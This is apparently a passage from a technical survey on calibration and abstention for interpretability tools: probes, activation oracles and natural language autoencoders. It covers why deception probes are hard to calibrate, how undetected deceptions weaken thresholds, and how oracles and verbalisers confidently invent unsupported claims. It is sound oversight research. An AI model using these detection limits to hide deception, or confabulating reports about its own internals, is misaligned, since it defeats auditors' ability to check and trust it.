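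A probe may work in distribution by detecting something that only correlates with the property of interest. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used a probe on the activations from a model's first 48 tokens of reasoning to predict whether the model would solve a logic puzzle. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758 on the first set of puzzles and 0.683 on a second. On the second set, token probabilities and simple facts about the puzzle, such as the length of the proof, gave an AUROC of 0.681.

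Given a correct and an incorrect answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, so difficulty alone did not explain its results. But if a probe relies partly on difficulty, its threshold could fail on tasks where difficulty looks different. Using a probe to abstain on 30% of finished answers raised accuracy on the rest by 4.2 points, but this improvement is not guaranteed on other tasks.

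### What each repair needs to know

When exchangeability fails, the auditor can sometimes restore a guarantee, but only with some knowledge of how the new inputs differ.

| Repair | What the auditor needs | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the calibration cases | Unlabelled inputs from real use | Every kind of input occurs in calibration, and similar activations have the same chance of each label as before |
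| Separate calibration for each group | Labelled cases from every group, and the group of each new input | New cases resemble calibration cases from the same group |
| Calibration across tasks | Labelled cases from many tasks | The new task is exchangeable with the earlier tasks |
| A separate novelty detector | Familiar inputs, to limit false alarms | The difference is visible to the detector |

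*Reweighting* gives more influence to kinds of cases that are rarer in the calibration set than in use. Suppose 80 of 100 calibration conversations are short and 20 are long, but half of the conversations in real use are long. Each short conversation gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each long one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The auditor then chooses the threshold by total weight instead of by number of cases. This makes the threshold less precise, because the weighted set is worth only about 64 equally weighted cases.

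If the calibration set has no long conversations, reweighting the other examples can't make up for it. A new task probably poses the same problem. When Azizian and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, biology and mathematics formed separate clusters, so biology questions would be of little use for calibrating a probe on mathematics, however the auditor weighted them.

*Calibration by group* gives each known group, such as each language, its own threshold. The groups can also be the labels. Azizian and colleagues set their thresholds using only wrong answers, so a change in the share of wrong answers doesn't affect the thresholds, but a change in what wrong answers look like does. Each group needs enough cases to set its threshold.

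*Calibration across tasks* counts each task as one case. If the tasks are exchangeable, a new task has a 1 in 7 chance of being worse than all six earlier ones. A threshold that works on all six therefore has only about an 86% chance of working on the new one, and more questions from the same six tasks can't raise that chance. Azizian and colleagues split their calibration tasks into parts of 1,000 cases to suit the multi-task method, but two parts of one dataset are far more alike than two different tasks.

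*A novelty detector* needs the least information, because it examines the activation instead of the probe's score. With 99 familiar inputs, the auditor can measure how far each is from typical activations and abstain on any new input farther away than the 95th smallest distance. On average, this rejects at most 5% of familiar inputs, but the auditor doesn't know how many unfamiliar inputs it catches. The three-class probes show that some detector could recognise the invented names, but a simple distance measure might miss them if ordinary statements vary more in other directions.

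### Why deception is a hard case

The behaviours that Ashok and May studied are easy to label. The auditor runs the model, sees whether it refused, and adds the case to the calibration set. If the inputs change, the auditor can collect new cases in the same way. The auditor can't label successful deception this way, because the model's output doesn't reveal it.

Suppose an auditor has 99 verified honest conversations and no verified deceptions. A conformal rule that calibrates each label separately excludes a label only if the new case fits it worse than nearly all calibration cases with that label. Without any deceptive cases, the rule can never exclude "deceptive", so the probe can return both labels or "deceptive" alone, but never "honest" alone. A result of "deceptive" alone shows only that the conversation is unlike the honest ones, and it may still be an honest conversation on an unusual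 subject.

The auditor can create deceptive examples by telling a model to lie or by planting secrets in it, as Cywiński and colleagues did, but the guarantee then covers only deception of that kind. A model that deceives without being set up to may have different activations, and may deceive only in situations the auditor didn't test. The poor transfer that Azizian and colleagues found between question types is a reason for caution, although they studied mistakes rather than lies.

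Labels from real use are also unreliable. A false statement is a lie only if the model had better information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that labels based on human knowledge may not match what a model has learned. So to verify a deception, the auditor needs to know what the model represented as true, which is what the probe is supposed to reveal.

Undetected deceptions can also be mislabeled as honest conversations in the calibration set. If the auditor allows false alarms on 1% of honest conversations, the threshold is the highest of the 99 calibration scores. If that score came from an undetected deception, the probe would catch similar deceptions at most half the time.

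An auditor with reliably honest calibration cases can still limit false alarms, however rare deception is. To limit missed deceptions too, the auditor needs examples of the kind of deception the probe is meant to detect. For example, by testing the probe on planted secrets, the auditor might establish that it detects at least 90% of secrets planted in the same way. For other kinds of deception, the auditor can't tell from a low score whether the answer is honest.

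## Can a tool that describes activations in words say how sure it is?

An auditor can use thresholds to turn a probe's score into "yes", "no" or "undetermined", but an activation verbaliser produces a sentence, which often reads the same whether the tool has decoded the activation or guessed. To attach a useful confidence to that sentence, the auditor has to look at something other than its content.

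### What the training rewards

An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with further training. The auditor runs a prompt through the target model, records some activations, and inserts them at placeholder positions in the oracle's own prompt, followed by a question. If h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and v is the recorded one, the oracle continues from

h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

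It therefore receives the direction of v but not its length.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on questions about an assistant's instructions, on yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, and on predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations. Training raises the probability of the answer supplied with each example. Suppose that, given an activation, there is a 60% chance that the assistant was told to talk like a pirate and a 40% chance that it was told to talk like a sailor. The ideal oracle assigns those probabilities to the two answers, but the user sees only the one it writes. Training doesn't reward the oracle for writing "I can't tell from this activation", because that isn't the expected answer in either case.

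Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) think in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that the questions about instructions make the problem worse, because many ask for details that are hard to recover from the activations. This may teach the oracle to guess or stay vague.

A natural language autoencoder learns without questions. Its two models, the verbaliser and the reconstructor, first train on summaries of text that another language model wrote. The verbaliser then writes several descriptions of each activation h, the reconstructor turns each description into an estimate ĥ, and the verbaliser receives the reward

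−‖h − ĥ‖².

Researchers track progress by the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it makes no error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

Under this reward, "undetermined" is a very poor description, since the reconstructor could only return something like the average activation. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) ended every starting summary with an uninformative sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbaliser learned to copy the sentence, then dropped it completely within 100 steps of reward training. A standard caveat would probably disappear in the same way.

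The reward also never compares a description with a false alternative. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the consequences on one released autoencoder, using its own reconstructor to judge which of several descriptions best matched an activation. The verbaliser's description was judged a better match than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It was judged a better match than a copy of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time in 35 cases, which is not clearly better than chance given the standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The test counted the original description as true, although it may have contained errors.

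### Five ways to measure an oracle's confidence

Torrielli and colleagues tested whether an auditor can recover the missing confidence. They used secret-word models like the one Cywiński and colleagues built, one for each of 20 words. They combined each word with 100 prompts to the target model, such as "Hint me", and three questions to the oracle, such as "What is the secret word in this text?", which gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle.

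The oracle received activations from the last ten tokens of the prompt, but none of the text. Without activations, its input would be identical for all 20 words, so it could be right at most one time in 20. The researchers used four oracles, built on two Qwen and two Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, and compared five methods:

- *Listed candidates*: a program scores each of the 20 words as an answer and rescales the scores to add up to 1. The highest-scoring word is the answer, and its share is the confidence.
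- *Agreement*: the oracle answers 20 times with some randomness. The most common answer wins, and its share is the confidence.
- *Word probability*: the oracle answers once, and the confidence is the probability it gave to the answer word.
- *Confidence labels*: the program asks how confident the oracle is, offers five labels from "very low" to "very high", and uses the probability of "very high".
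- *Self-report*: the oracle writes a number from 0 to 100.

Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then expected calibration error (lower is better), then AUROC (higher is better).

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed candidates | 65% / 0.078 / 0.940 | 53% / 0.080 / 0.936 | 59% / 0.090 / 0.922 | 55% / 0.131 / 0.959 |
| Agreement | 40% / 0.057 / 0.829 | 23% / 0.147 / 0.851 | 22% / 0.177 / 0.724 | 43% / 0.134 / 0.887 |
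| Word probability | 41% / 0.255 / 0.840 | 23% / 0.131 / 0.835 | 22% / 0.037 / 0.666 | 43% / 0.151 / 0.905 |
| Confidence labels | 41% / 0.425 / 0.812 | 23% / 0.069 / 0.778 | 22% / 0.181 / 0.635 | 43% / 0.088 / 0.813 |
| Self-report | 41% / 0.582 / 0.516 | 23% / 0.753 / 0.404 | 22% / 0.783 / 0.500 | 43% / 0.562 / 0.531 |

Listing the candidates gave the highest accuracy and the best separation on all four oracles. Its calibration error was never the lowest, but it was never badly calibrated. If an auditor kept only the more confident half of its answers, at least 90% of them would be right on each oracle.

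The self-reported numbers did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time and was right 22% of the time. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers, on average, to its wrong answers. The same question was informative when the program read the probabilities of the five labels instead of a written reply. "Very high" was the most probable label on nearly every sample, but its exact probability tended to be higher when the answer was right. Torrielli and colleagues suspect that chat training makes models habitually state high confidence, and that this affects what they write more than the underlying probabilities.

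### Why a list of candidates helps

A language model divides its probability among everything it could write. Suppose there are 20 candidate words, and an oracle gives 12% to "moon", 3% to the other 19 combined, 40% to "secret", and the rest to other text. It will probably write "secret", which isn't useful because it isn't a candidate. If we count only the candidates, "moon" gets 12/15, or 80%.

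The errors fit this account. Between 98% and 100% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidates. They were either blank or words such as "secret" or "password". On these samples, scoring the list found the right word 32% to 48% of the time. It also found the word in about a quarter of the samples where none of the 20 sampled answers mentioned it. An auditor who reads only what the oracle writes would therefore miss information that the oracle has.

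However, the list has to contain the answer, as it always did in these experiments. If the secret word were "river" and the list left it out, the shares of the other words would still add up to 1, and one of them might get a high share. The method cannot report "none of these" unless the auditor adds a separate check.

That rules out the method for an auditor looking for an unknown goal, because no one can list every objective that training might have given a model the way one can list 20 words for a guessing game. The auditor can list suspected goals and see which fits best, but the real goal may not be on the list. The auditor therefore has to use free text, where agreement and word probability still separated right from wrong answers on all four oracles, though only moderately on Gemma-2-9B.

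### Calibrating free-text answers

The agreement method depends on temperature, which controls how random the samples are. At a temperature of 0.3, the Gemma-2-9B oracle repeated itself so often that the calibration error was 0.613. At 1.75, the error was 0.040, and accuracy fell only from 21.8% to 20.2%. The table above uses a temperature of 1.0, which Torrielli and colleagues recommend when there are no labelled examples.

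With labelled examples, an auditor can choose the temperature at which the average agreement equals the oracle's accuracy. Five secret words with known answers were enough to bring the calibration error on the other words close to the best achievable. Ten samples per question gave most of the benefit of 20. Injecting the activation at five different strengths and using agreement across them as the confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than repeated sampling on every oracle, and not at all on Gemma-2-9B.

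Labelled examples help less when the new secrets differ from those in the examples. On Qwen3-8B, the oracle found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" only 12%. Torrielli and colleagues fitted a correction to the word probabilities on a random half of the samples, which cut the calibration error on the other half from 0.258 to 0.018, but all 20 words occurred in both halves. When they fitted the correction on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the error fell only from 0.172 to 0.128. A real audit concerns a new secret, so the second result is more relevant, and for this purpose the study has 20 cases rather than 6,000.

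### Vague answers and confident inventions

The secret-word task suits oracles fairly well because the answer is a single word. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the released Qwen3 oracles on tasks less like their training. Many answers, about half of the free-text ones according to Torrielli and colleagues, were too vague to prove wrong. When pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up.

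An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. Much of its training consists of predicting nearby words, so it may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, which Jakkli and colleagues call *text inversion*. Or it may answer from its own general knowledge. In three tasks where text inversion could not help, the oracles did no better than chance, or barely better:

- Asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model had written it, the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem.
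- It could not reliably tell whether the target model had changed its answer to please the user, when the written reasoning did not mention the user.
- It could not identify what confused the target model about a puzzle with missing information.

Poorly set thresholds may partly explain the second failure. Bauer and colleagues found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions whatever the evidence. On a similar task about pleasing the user, an oracle was only 50% accurate, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. An auditor would therefore be mistaken to treat the default "No" as a finding. With labelled cases, the auditor could set two thresholds on the score difference and report "undetermined" between them.

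### Keeping only the answers that recur

Bauer and colleagues sample the oracle's answer ten times, and the tool abstains unless at least eight samples agree. On the secret-word task, accuracy without this filter was 46.6%. With it, the tool answered 19.4% of questions and got 94.3% of those right.

For every 1,000 questions, the unfiltered tool gives 466 right answers and 534 wrong ones. The filtered tool gives 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, and abstains 806 times. The filter removes 98% of the wrong answers, but also 61% of the right ones. A lower agreement threshold would keep more right answers, but also more wrong ones.

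The 94.3% is an observed rate, not a guarantee. To get a bound on selective risk, the auditor could apply Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure to the agreement scores, using a calibration set with many different secrets.

Agreement between samples also can't reveal an error that the oracle repeats. If an oracle answers "12" to every arithmetic problem, all ten samples agree and the filter accepts the answer. Stability certificates have the same weakness. Jakkli and colleagues recommend running the oracle without activations as a standard check. If it still answers "12", the answer does not come from the target model, and the tool should abstain even if all the samples agree.

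Better training reduces the problem. Bauer and colleagues created training questions by having a language model split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This and other changes, such as reading several layers at once, raised a combined score for avoiding false or confused answers from 68.8% to 84.6%, and a score for specific answers, on which chance is 0, from 0.076 to 0.205. The new questions encourage less guessing, but they still don't train the oracle to decline a question that the activations cannot answer.

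### How much of a description is unsupported?

Natural language autoencoders write longer texts, so one description can contain both true and false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split each description into claims and compare them with the text the target model had read. The judging model labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and had to quote evidence for the first two labels. It skipped predictions about later text and claims about the target model's hidden computation.

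In four released autoencoders, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims was 92.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, 83.1% for Gemma-3-12B, 76.3% for Gemma-3-27B and 76.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. One description for Qwen made up three names as a singer's real name, although the text stated the correct one.

The descriptions were still useful. A language model that saw only the descriptions correctly answered questions about the text's topic, tone and grammar 79% to 86% of the time. It picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

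Lek and colleagues also trained new autoencoders for three models and tracked them during training. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful, but unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common. An index averaging these two faults had correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 with the fraction of variance explained. Both quantities rise during training, so the correlations alone do not show that better reconstruction causes more unsupported claims.

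Zhang and Turner found that the accuracy of claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during training on Qwen2.5-7B. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) describes a run on Qwen3.6-27B in which the fraction of variance explained more than doubled, yet about 90% of specific claims, such as names and numbers, had no support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude models and found that the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat.

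Good reconstruction does not require true claims. Zhang and Turner trained one autoencoder from deliberately false summaries. It explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were wrong. They suggest two reasons. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that part of a description matters most for reconstruction. The false claims may also vary with the text in a regular way, which the reconstructor can learn to decode.

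### Unsupported by the text, but true of the activation?

A claim without support in the text may still describe the activation correctly. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions indicated, before any plausible cue in the text, that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. A judge comparing that claim with the message would call it unsupported. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to find faulty training data, which paired foreign-language prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language.

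Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide more systematic evidence. They took texts that did not state the author's age group, native language or historical period, and asked Qwen3-8B to identify them. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The activations evidently held information that the text did not state and the model could not report when asked directly.

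Support in the text also does not prove that a claim is true of the activation. A verbaliser that detects the theme of a passage can generate plausible details, and some will match the text even if the activation does not encode them. The figures of 76% to 93% therefore measure how often claims lack support in the text, and the share of claims that are false of the activations is unknown.

### Rewarding partial answers

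Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to a blind spot in the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities. But right and left average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the reconstructor can't make a better estimate with the description than without it. For activations scaled to length 1, the lowest possible average loss is

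2 − 2‖μ‖,

where μ is the average of all activations that fit the description. Here μ is zero and the loss is 2 in both cases, so a correct partial answer earns nothing.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation, and the reconstructor must remove it with the help of the description. If the noisy activation lies about halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" rules out up, leaving right. The reward adds up the reconstructor's success over many noise levels, from almost pure noise to almost none. In this example, "horizontal" earns about log 2, or 0.69, more than an empty description, which is the information gained by halving the number of equally likely possibilities.

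The table shows the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted after training with each reward.

| Target model | Ordinary reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions were about as useful as before for questions about the text. Flow-NLA was slightly better on Gemma and slightly worse on the other two models at predicting whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Flow-NLA is an improvement, but most claims in its descriptions still lack support. Unsupported details can also still increase the new reward if they help predict the activation. The reconstructor can now represent several possibilities at once, but the reader still gets a text without probabilities.

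### Which claims deserve more trust?

A few signals help a reader judge which claims are likely to be true. Zhang and Turner report that, for the autoencoder on Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims recur more often than false ones in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average, but the differences were too noisy to judge a single claim. In practice, Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm what they find by independent methods, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

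These rules of thumb come without the calibration errors and AUROCs that Torrielli and colleagues measured for oracles. An auditor could get such figures by scoring each claim on how often it recurs and checking the scores against known answers. But the available answers are mostly about the text, and a score that works for claims about the text may not work for claims about what the model believes or intends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly caution that a 20% reading on their measure of whether a model suspects a test doesn't mean the model suspects one 20% of the time, though the measure rises and falls as expected when they change the situation.

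### Rewarding true claims

Bazzani and Mossing trained directly against false claims. They took autoencoders that had already been trained for 500 steps and trained them for 50 more with a second reward, for accuracy. A language model compared each description with the text and with four continuations sampled from the target model, then scored the description's accuracy from 1 to 9. This score accounted for about half the variation in the total reward.

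The short extra phase made claims about the text substantially more accurate. Most other abilities did not change noticeably, though the autoencoders became worse at detecting concepts researchers had injected into the activations. A judge's vagueness rating for the descriptions rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

In an earlier experiment, the researchers penalised false claims throughout training. This also reduced them, but mainly because the descriptions contained less information. For example, one text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary autoencoder placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, both wrong. The supervised autoencoder described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is correct but would fit thousands of other texts.

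This is to be expected when errors are penalised more than silence. Suppose a correct detail earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and a vague phrase earns nothing. A verbaliser with a 30% chance of naming the right university would average 0.3 − 1.4 = −1.1 points by guessing, so it does better to write "a university". The rubric for the short phase gives almost no credit to true but empty statements, but this does not make a risky guess worthwhile, so preventing vagueness requires an explicit penalty for it.

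A vague description is a kind of abstention, but it is harder to use than the word "undetermined". Readers can't tell which question the tool left unanswered, or whether the information was missing from the activation or only from the description. Words such as "likely" can't replace a confidence score until someone checks how often the claims they accompany are right.

The rubric also doesn't reward or penalise statements about the model's inner state, because the judge can't check them, though these are the claims that matter most in an audit. A verbaliser could learn to describe the text accurately while its claims about the model's intentions stayed as unreliable as before. Readers might then trust those claims more, because everything they could check was right.

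A description's failure to mention something is also inconclusive. As training went on, the descriptions contained less information about how Qwen3-8B solved mathematics problems and when a text was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser drops information that contributes little to reconstruction. If a description doesn't mention deception, the model may not be deceiving anyone, or the verbaliser may have used its limited space for something else.

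## How much information does abstention cost?

A verbaliser can avoid false claims by being vague, and other tools can just as easily meet a guarantee without giving the auditor any information. A tool that never answers makes no errors, so it satisfies any limit on selective risk. A tool that reports no features has a false discovery rate of zero. A tool can guarantee that its list contains the secret word by listing all 20 candidates. It can even achieve exactly 90% coverage without using the target model, by returning all 20 words nine times out of ten and an empty list otherwise. An auditor therefore needs to measure how informative the answers are as well as how often they are wrong.

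### Measuring what an answer rules out

For a list of candidates, one can measure informativeness by how far the list narrows the possibilities:

informativeness = 1 − log(candidates left) / log(candidates at the start).

With 20 candidate words, a single word scores 1, a list of two scores 0.77, a list of five scores 0.46, and the full list scores 0. An empty list rules out every candidate, including the correct one, so it should count as an abstention and score 0.

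For an interval, the simplest measure is its width relative to the range of possible values. If an attribution can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, an interval from 0.18 to 0.42 rules out 88% of the range. An interval from −0.07 to 0.17 rules out just as much but doesn't show whether the attribution is positive or negative. An auditor who only needs signs should count the features whose intervals exclude zero.

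*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) defines *certified information gain* for maps in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. The tool may report a broader class that covers several detailed ones. The measure applies the formula above to each pixel, using the number of detailed classes that the reported class covers, and averages the results over the image. Wrong pixels and abstentions score 0. With 19 detailed classes, a correct detailed label scores 1 and a correct group of four classes scores 0.53.

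In a map of important and unimportant pixels, the rarer label is more informative. If 10% of pixels are important, the label "important" conveys log₂(1/0.1) = 3.3 bits, while "unimportant" conveys only log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits. A tool that certifies only unimportant pixels can therefore have a high answer rate but convey very little information.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, extend the idea to sentences. They count how many people in Wikidata, a public database, fit a claim. Of about 12.4 million people, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. An auditor could score an activation description in the same way by using a sample of texts to estimate the share that each claim fits.

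### Scoring a tool that may abstain

Suppose three tools each look for the secret word in 100 models. Tools A and B name one word when they answer, while tool C lists four. A list counts as right if it contains the secret word.

| Tool | Models answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Right answers × informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | 10% | 18 × 1 = 18 |
| B | 60 | 6 | 10% | 54 × 1 = 54 |
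| C | 60 | 6 | 10% | 54 × 0.54 = 29 |

All three have the same selective risk, but B finds three times as many secrets as A, and its answers are more specific than C's.

A fixed price for abstaining turns errors and abstentions into one score. In the version that Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, uses, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t. By Chow's rule, with d = 1 − t, the tool should answer when its probability of being right exceeds t. Compared with always abstaining, a tool gains

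answer rate × (accuracy on answered questions − t).

The ranking of the two tools depends on t, the score for abstaining. At t = 0.75, A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.84, while always abstaining scores 0.75. At t = 0.95, A scores 0.94 and B scores 0.92, because a tool that is right 90% of the time scores less by answering than by abstaining, and B answers more often.

This score gives C's correct lists the same credit as B's correct single words. If a correct list were given only its informativeness of 0.54, C would score 0.59 at t = 0.75, well below the score for always abstaining.

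When nobody can say how bad an abstention is compared with a wrong answer, researchers often report the area under the curve of selective risk against answer rate, where lower is better. This area averages over all answer rates, including ones the auditor would never use. Goren and colleagues replace the answer rate with the share of information that a text retains, so making the text vaguer counts as losing information.

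If a tool reports probabilities, one can score those directly with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score to a tool that states its true probabilities. A common one is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that the answer is right and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if not. Lower is better. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

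The calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, and uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. Suppose two tools each get 70 of 100 answers right, so the uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The first gives 70% confidence for every answer. The second gives 90% for 50 answers and is right on 45 of them, and gives 50% for the other 50 and is right on 25. Both have a calibration error of 0, but the second has a resolution of 0.04, so its Brier score is 0.17, compared with 0.21 for the first. At a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the second tool would answer 50 questions and the first would answer none.

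The Brier score is also linked to the losses from abstaining. If a tool answers whenever its stated probability of being right exceeds a threshold t, and loses 1 − t for withholding a right answer and t for giving a wrong one, then its Brier score is exactly twice its average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

### Retreating to a coarser claim

Sometimes a tool lacks the evidence for a specific claim but has enough for a broader one. Suppose a tool labels a sparse autoencoder feature 100 times, each time from a different random subset of the inputs that activate it. It outputs "crocodile" 55 times, "otter" 25 times, "heron" 17 times and "river" 3 times. If the tool requires 75% agreement to report a label, it can't report a crocodile feature, but it can report an animal feature because 97 of the labels are animals.

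Anani and colleagues' segmentation method first runs the network on a small batch of noisy copies of the image and compares the average probabilities of the two leading classes for each pixel. The closer these probabilities are, the broader the class it tests. It then counts votes on a fresh batch, because using the same copies to choose and test the class would invalidate the certificate.

On a dataset with 171 classes, at a medium noise level, allowing broader labels lowered the abstention rate from 28% to 18%. Certified information gain rose only from 0.52 to 0.54, because broader labels carry less information and some of them are wrong. A falling abstention rate can therefore exaggerate the benefit of broader labels.

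The method also needs a class hierarchy written in advance. Votes on a feature that responds to crocodile leather might split between "crocodile" and "handbag", whose common parent could be as broad as "thing". The auditor would learn more from the list of competing names than from the parent.

### Removing claims from a text

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply conformal prediction to generated text. They treat a text as the set of all more specific statements that would imply it. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" covers every town and farm in the state. Deleting claims enlarges this set, and a conformal threshold determines how much to delete:

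1. Split each answer into separate claims and score each claim by confidence.
2. Have people label the claims in a set of calibration answers, and record the highest score of any false claim in each answer.
3. With 99 calibration answers and a 90% target, take the 90th smallest of these scores as the threshold.
4. In a new answer, keep only claims that score above the threshold.

If the new answer is exchangeable with the calibration answers, there is at least a 90% probability that all the claims left after filtering are true. Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets, scoring each claim by how often it recurred in five further answers to the same question. Before filtering, only about a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% and kept about half the claims.

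An answer with no claims left counts as correct, which can make the results look much better than they are. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, separate the two parts:

chance of no false claim = share of empty answers + share of non-empty answers × their accuracy.

One experiment filtered claims from answers that GPT-6 Luna, a language model, gave to real search queries after looking up evidence. With a 95% target, the filter removed every claim from 83% of the answers, and 89% of the rest were fully supported. Empty answers counted as supported, so the overall rate was 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.89 = 0.98, although the user received an answer only 17% of the time. Across two models and three datasets, 17% to 60% of answers kept at least one claim.

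These figures come from 60 questions per dataset, and each model judged whether its own claims were supported. Each split had only 30 calibration questions, so a single high-scoring false claim could set the threshold. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports the same problem, with only 78% and 72% of non-empty answers fully supported in two cases.

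In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose also measuring whether the filtered text still contains enough to answer the question. They found that the guarantee failed when the calibration claims came from a different language model, and when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. After they added enough such false claims to the calibration answers, the filter met its target again but left many more answers empty.

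Deleting claims can also break an argument, because a later step may depend on a deleted one. To address this, *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the guarantee to reasoning. According to *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), the method uses a graph of which claims depend on which, but the true dependencies may be unknown in practice.

### Making claims less specific

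Goren and colleagues replace doubtful claims with broader ones instead of deleting them. For each doubtful claim, the language model writes increasingly general versions and outputs a confidence score for each. The tool keeps the most specific version whose score is above a threshold. Compared with deletion, this reduced the area under the curve of risk against retained information by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on a second dataset.

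Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, use a simpler setup in which each policy keeps a claim, replaces it with one broader version, or deletes it. A supported original claim earns 1 point, a supported broader one earns 0.6, a deletion earns 0, and any unsupported claim loses 1. They tested six policies on 11,705 claims written by GPT-5.4, and the table compares four of the policies.

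| Policy | Supported share of the claims kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Keep or withhold whole answers | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Keep or delete each claim | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Keep, broaden or delete each claim | 98.7% | 0.913 |

Withholding whole answers scored worse than keeping everything, because it discarded many supported claims along with the few unsupported ones. Broadening claims added little benefit over deleting them here. Most of the claims were already supported, so the published figures imply that only about 260, or 2%, ended up in a broader form.

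### What would this require for activation descriptions?

Most claims in activation descriptions lack support, so filtering or broadening them would lose much more information. Suppose each description contains two true and eight false claims, and a confidence score ranks a true claim above a false one 80% of the time. If the scores are independent, and those for true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that excludes all false claims from 90% of descriptions would keep only 15% of the true claims. About 65% of the descriptions would be empty, and 28% of the non-empty ones would still contain a false claim.

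The auditor would also need calibration descriptions in which every claim is labeled as true or false of the activation. Most existing labels show only whether the text supports a claim, so labels for claims about what the model believes would have to come from models with planted beliefs or goals.

The confidence score would also need to be chosen carefully. Goren and colleagues use the confidence that the model states in words, which worked well for ordinary facts. But when Torrielli and colleagues tested activation oracles, the oracles' written confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Agreement between repeated samples is a better starting point, and is close to what Mohri and Hashimoto used.

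### Do conformal rules beat a tuned threshold?

On a yes-or-no question, a conformal rule and an ordinary abstention rule both compare a score with one or two thresholds. They differ only in how they choose the thresholds, so a conformal rule can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than the score allows. Two comparisons from other fields show that the choice of rule can have little effect on error rates.

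In *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026) studied software that checks passport photographs against 14 requirements and can pass a photograph, flag a violation or request a retake. They chose the ordinary thresholds on the same calibration set as the conformal ones, aiming for about 10% abstention.

| Rule | Compliant cases flagged | Violations passed | Abstentions |
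|---|---|---|---|
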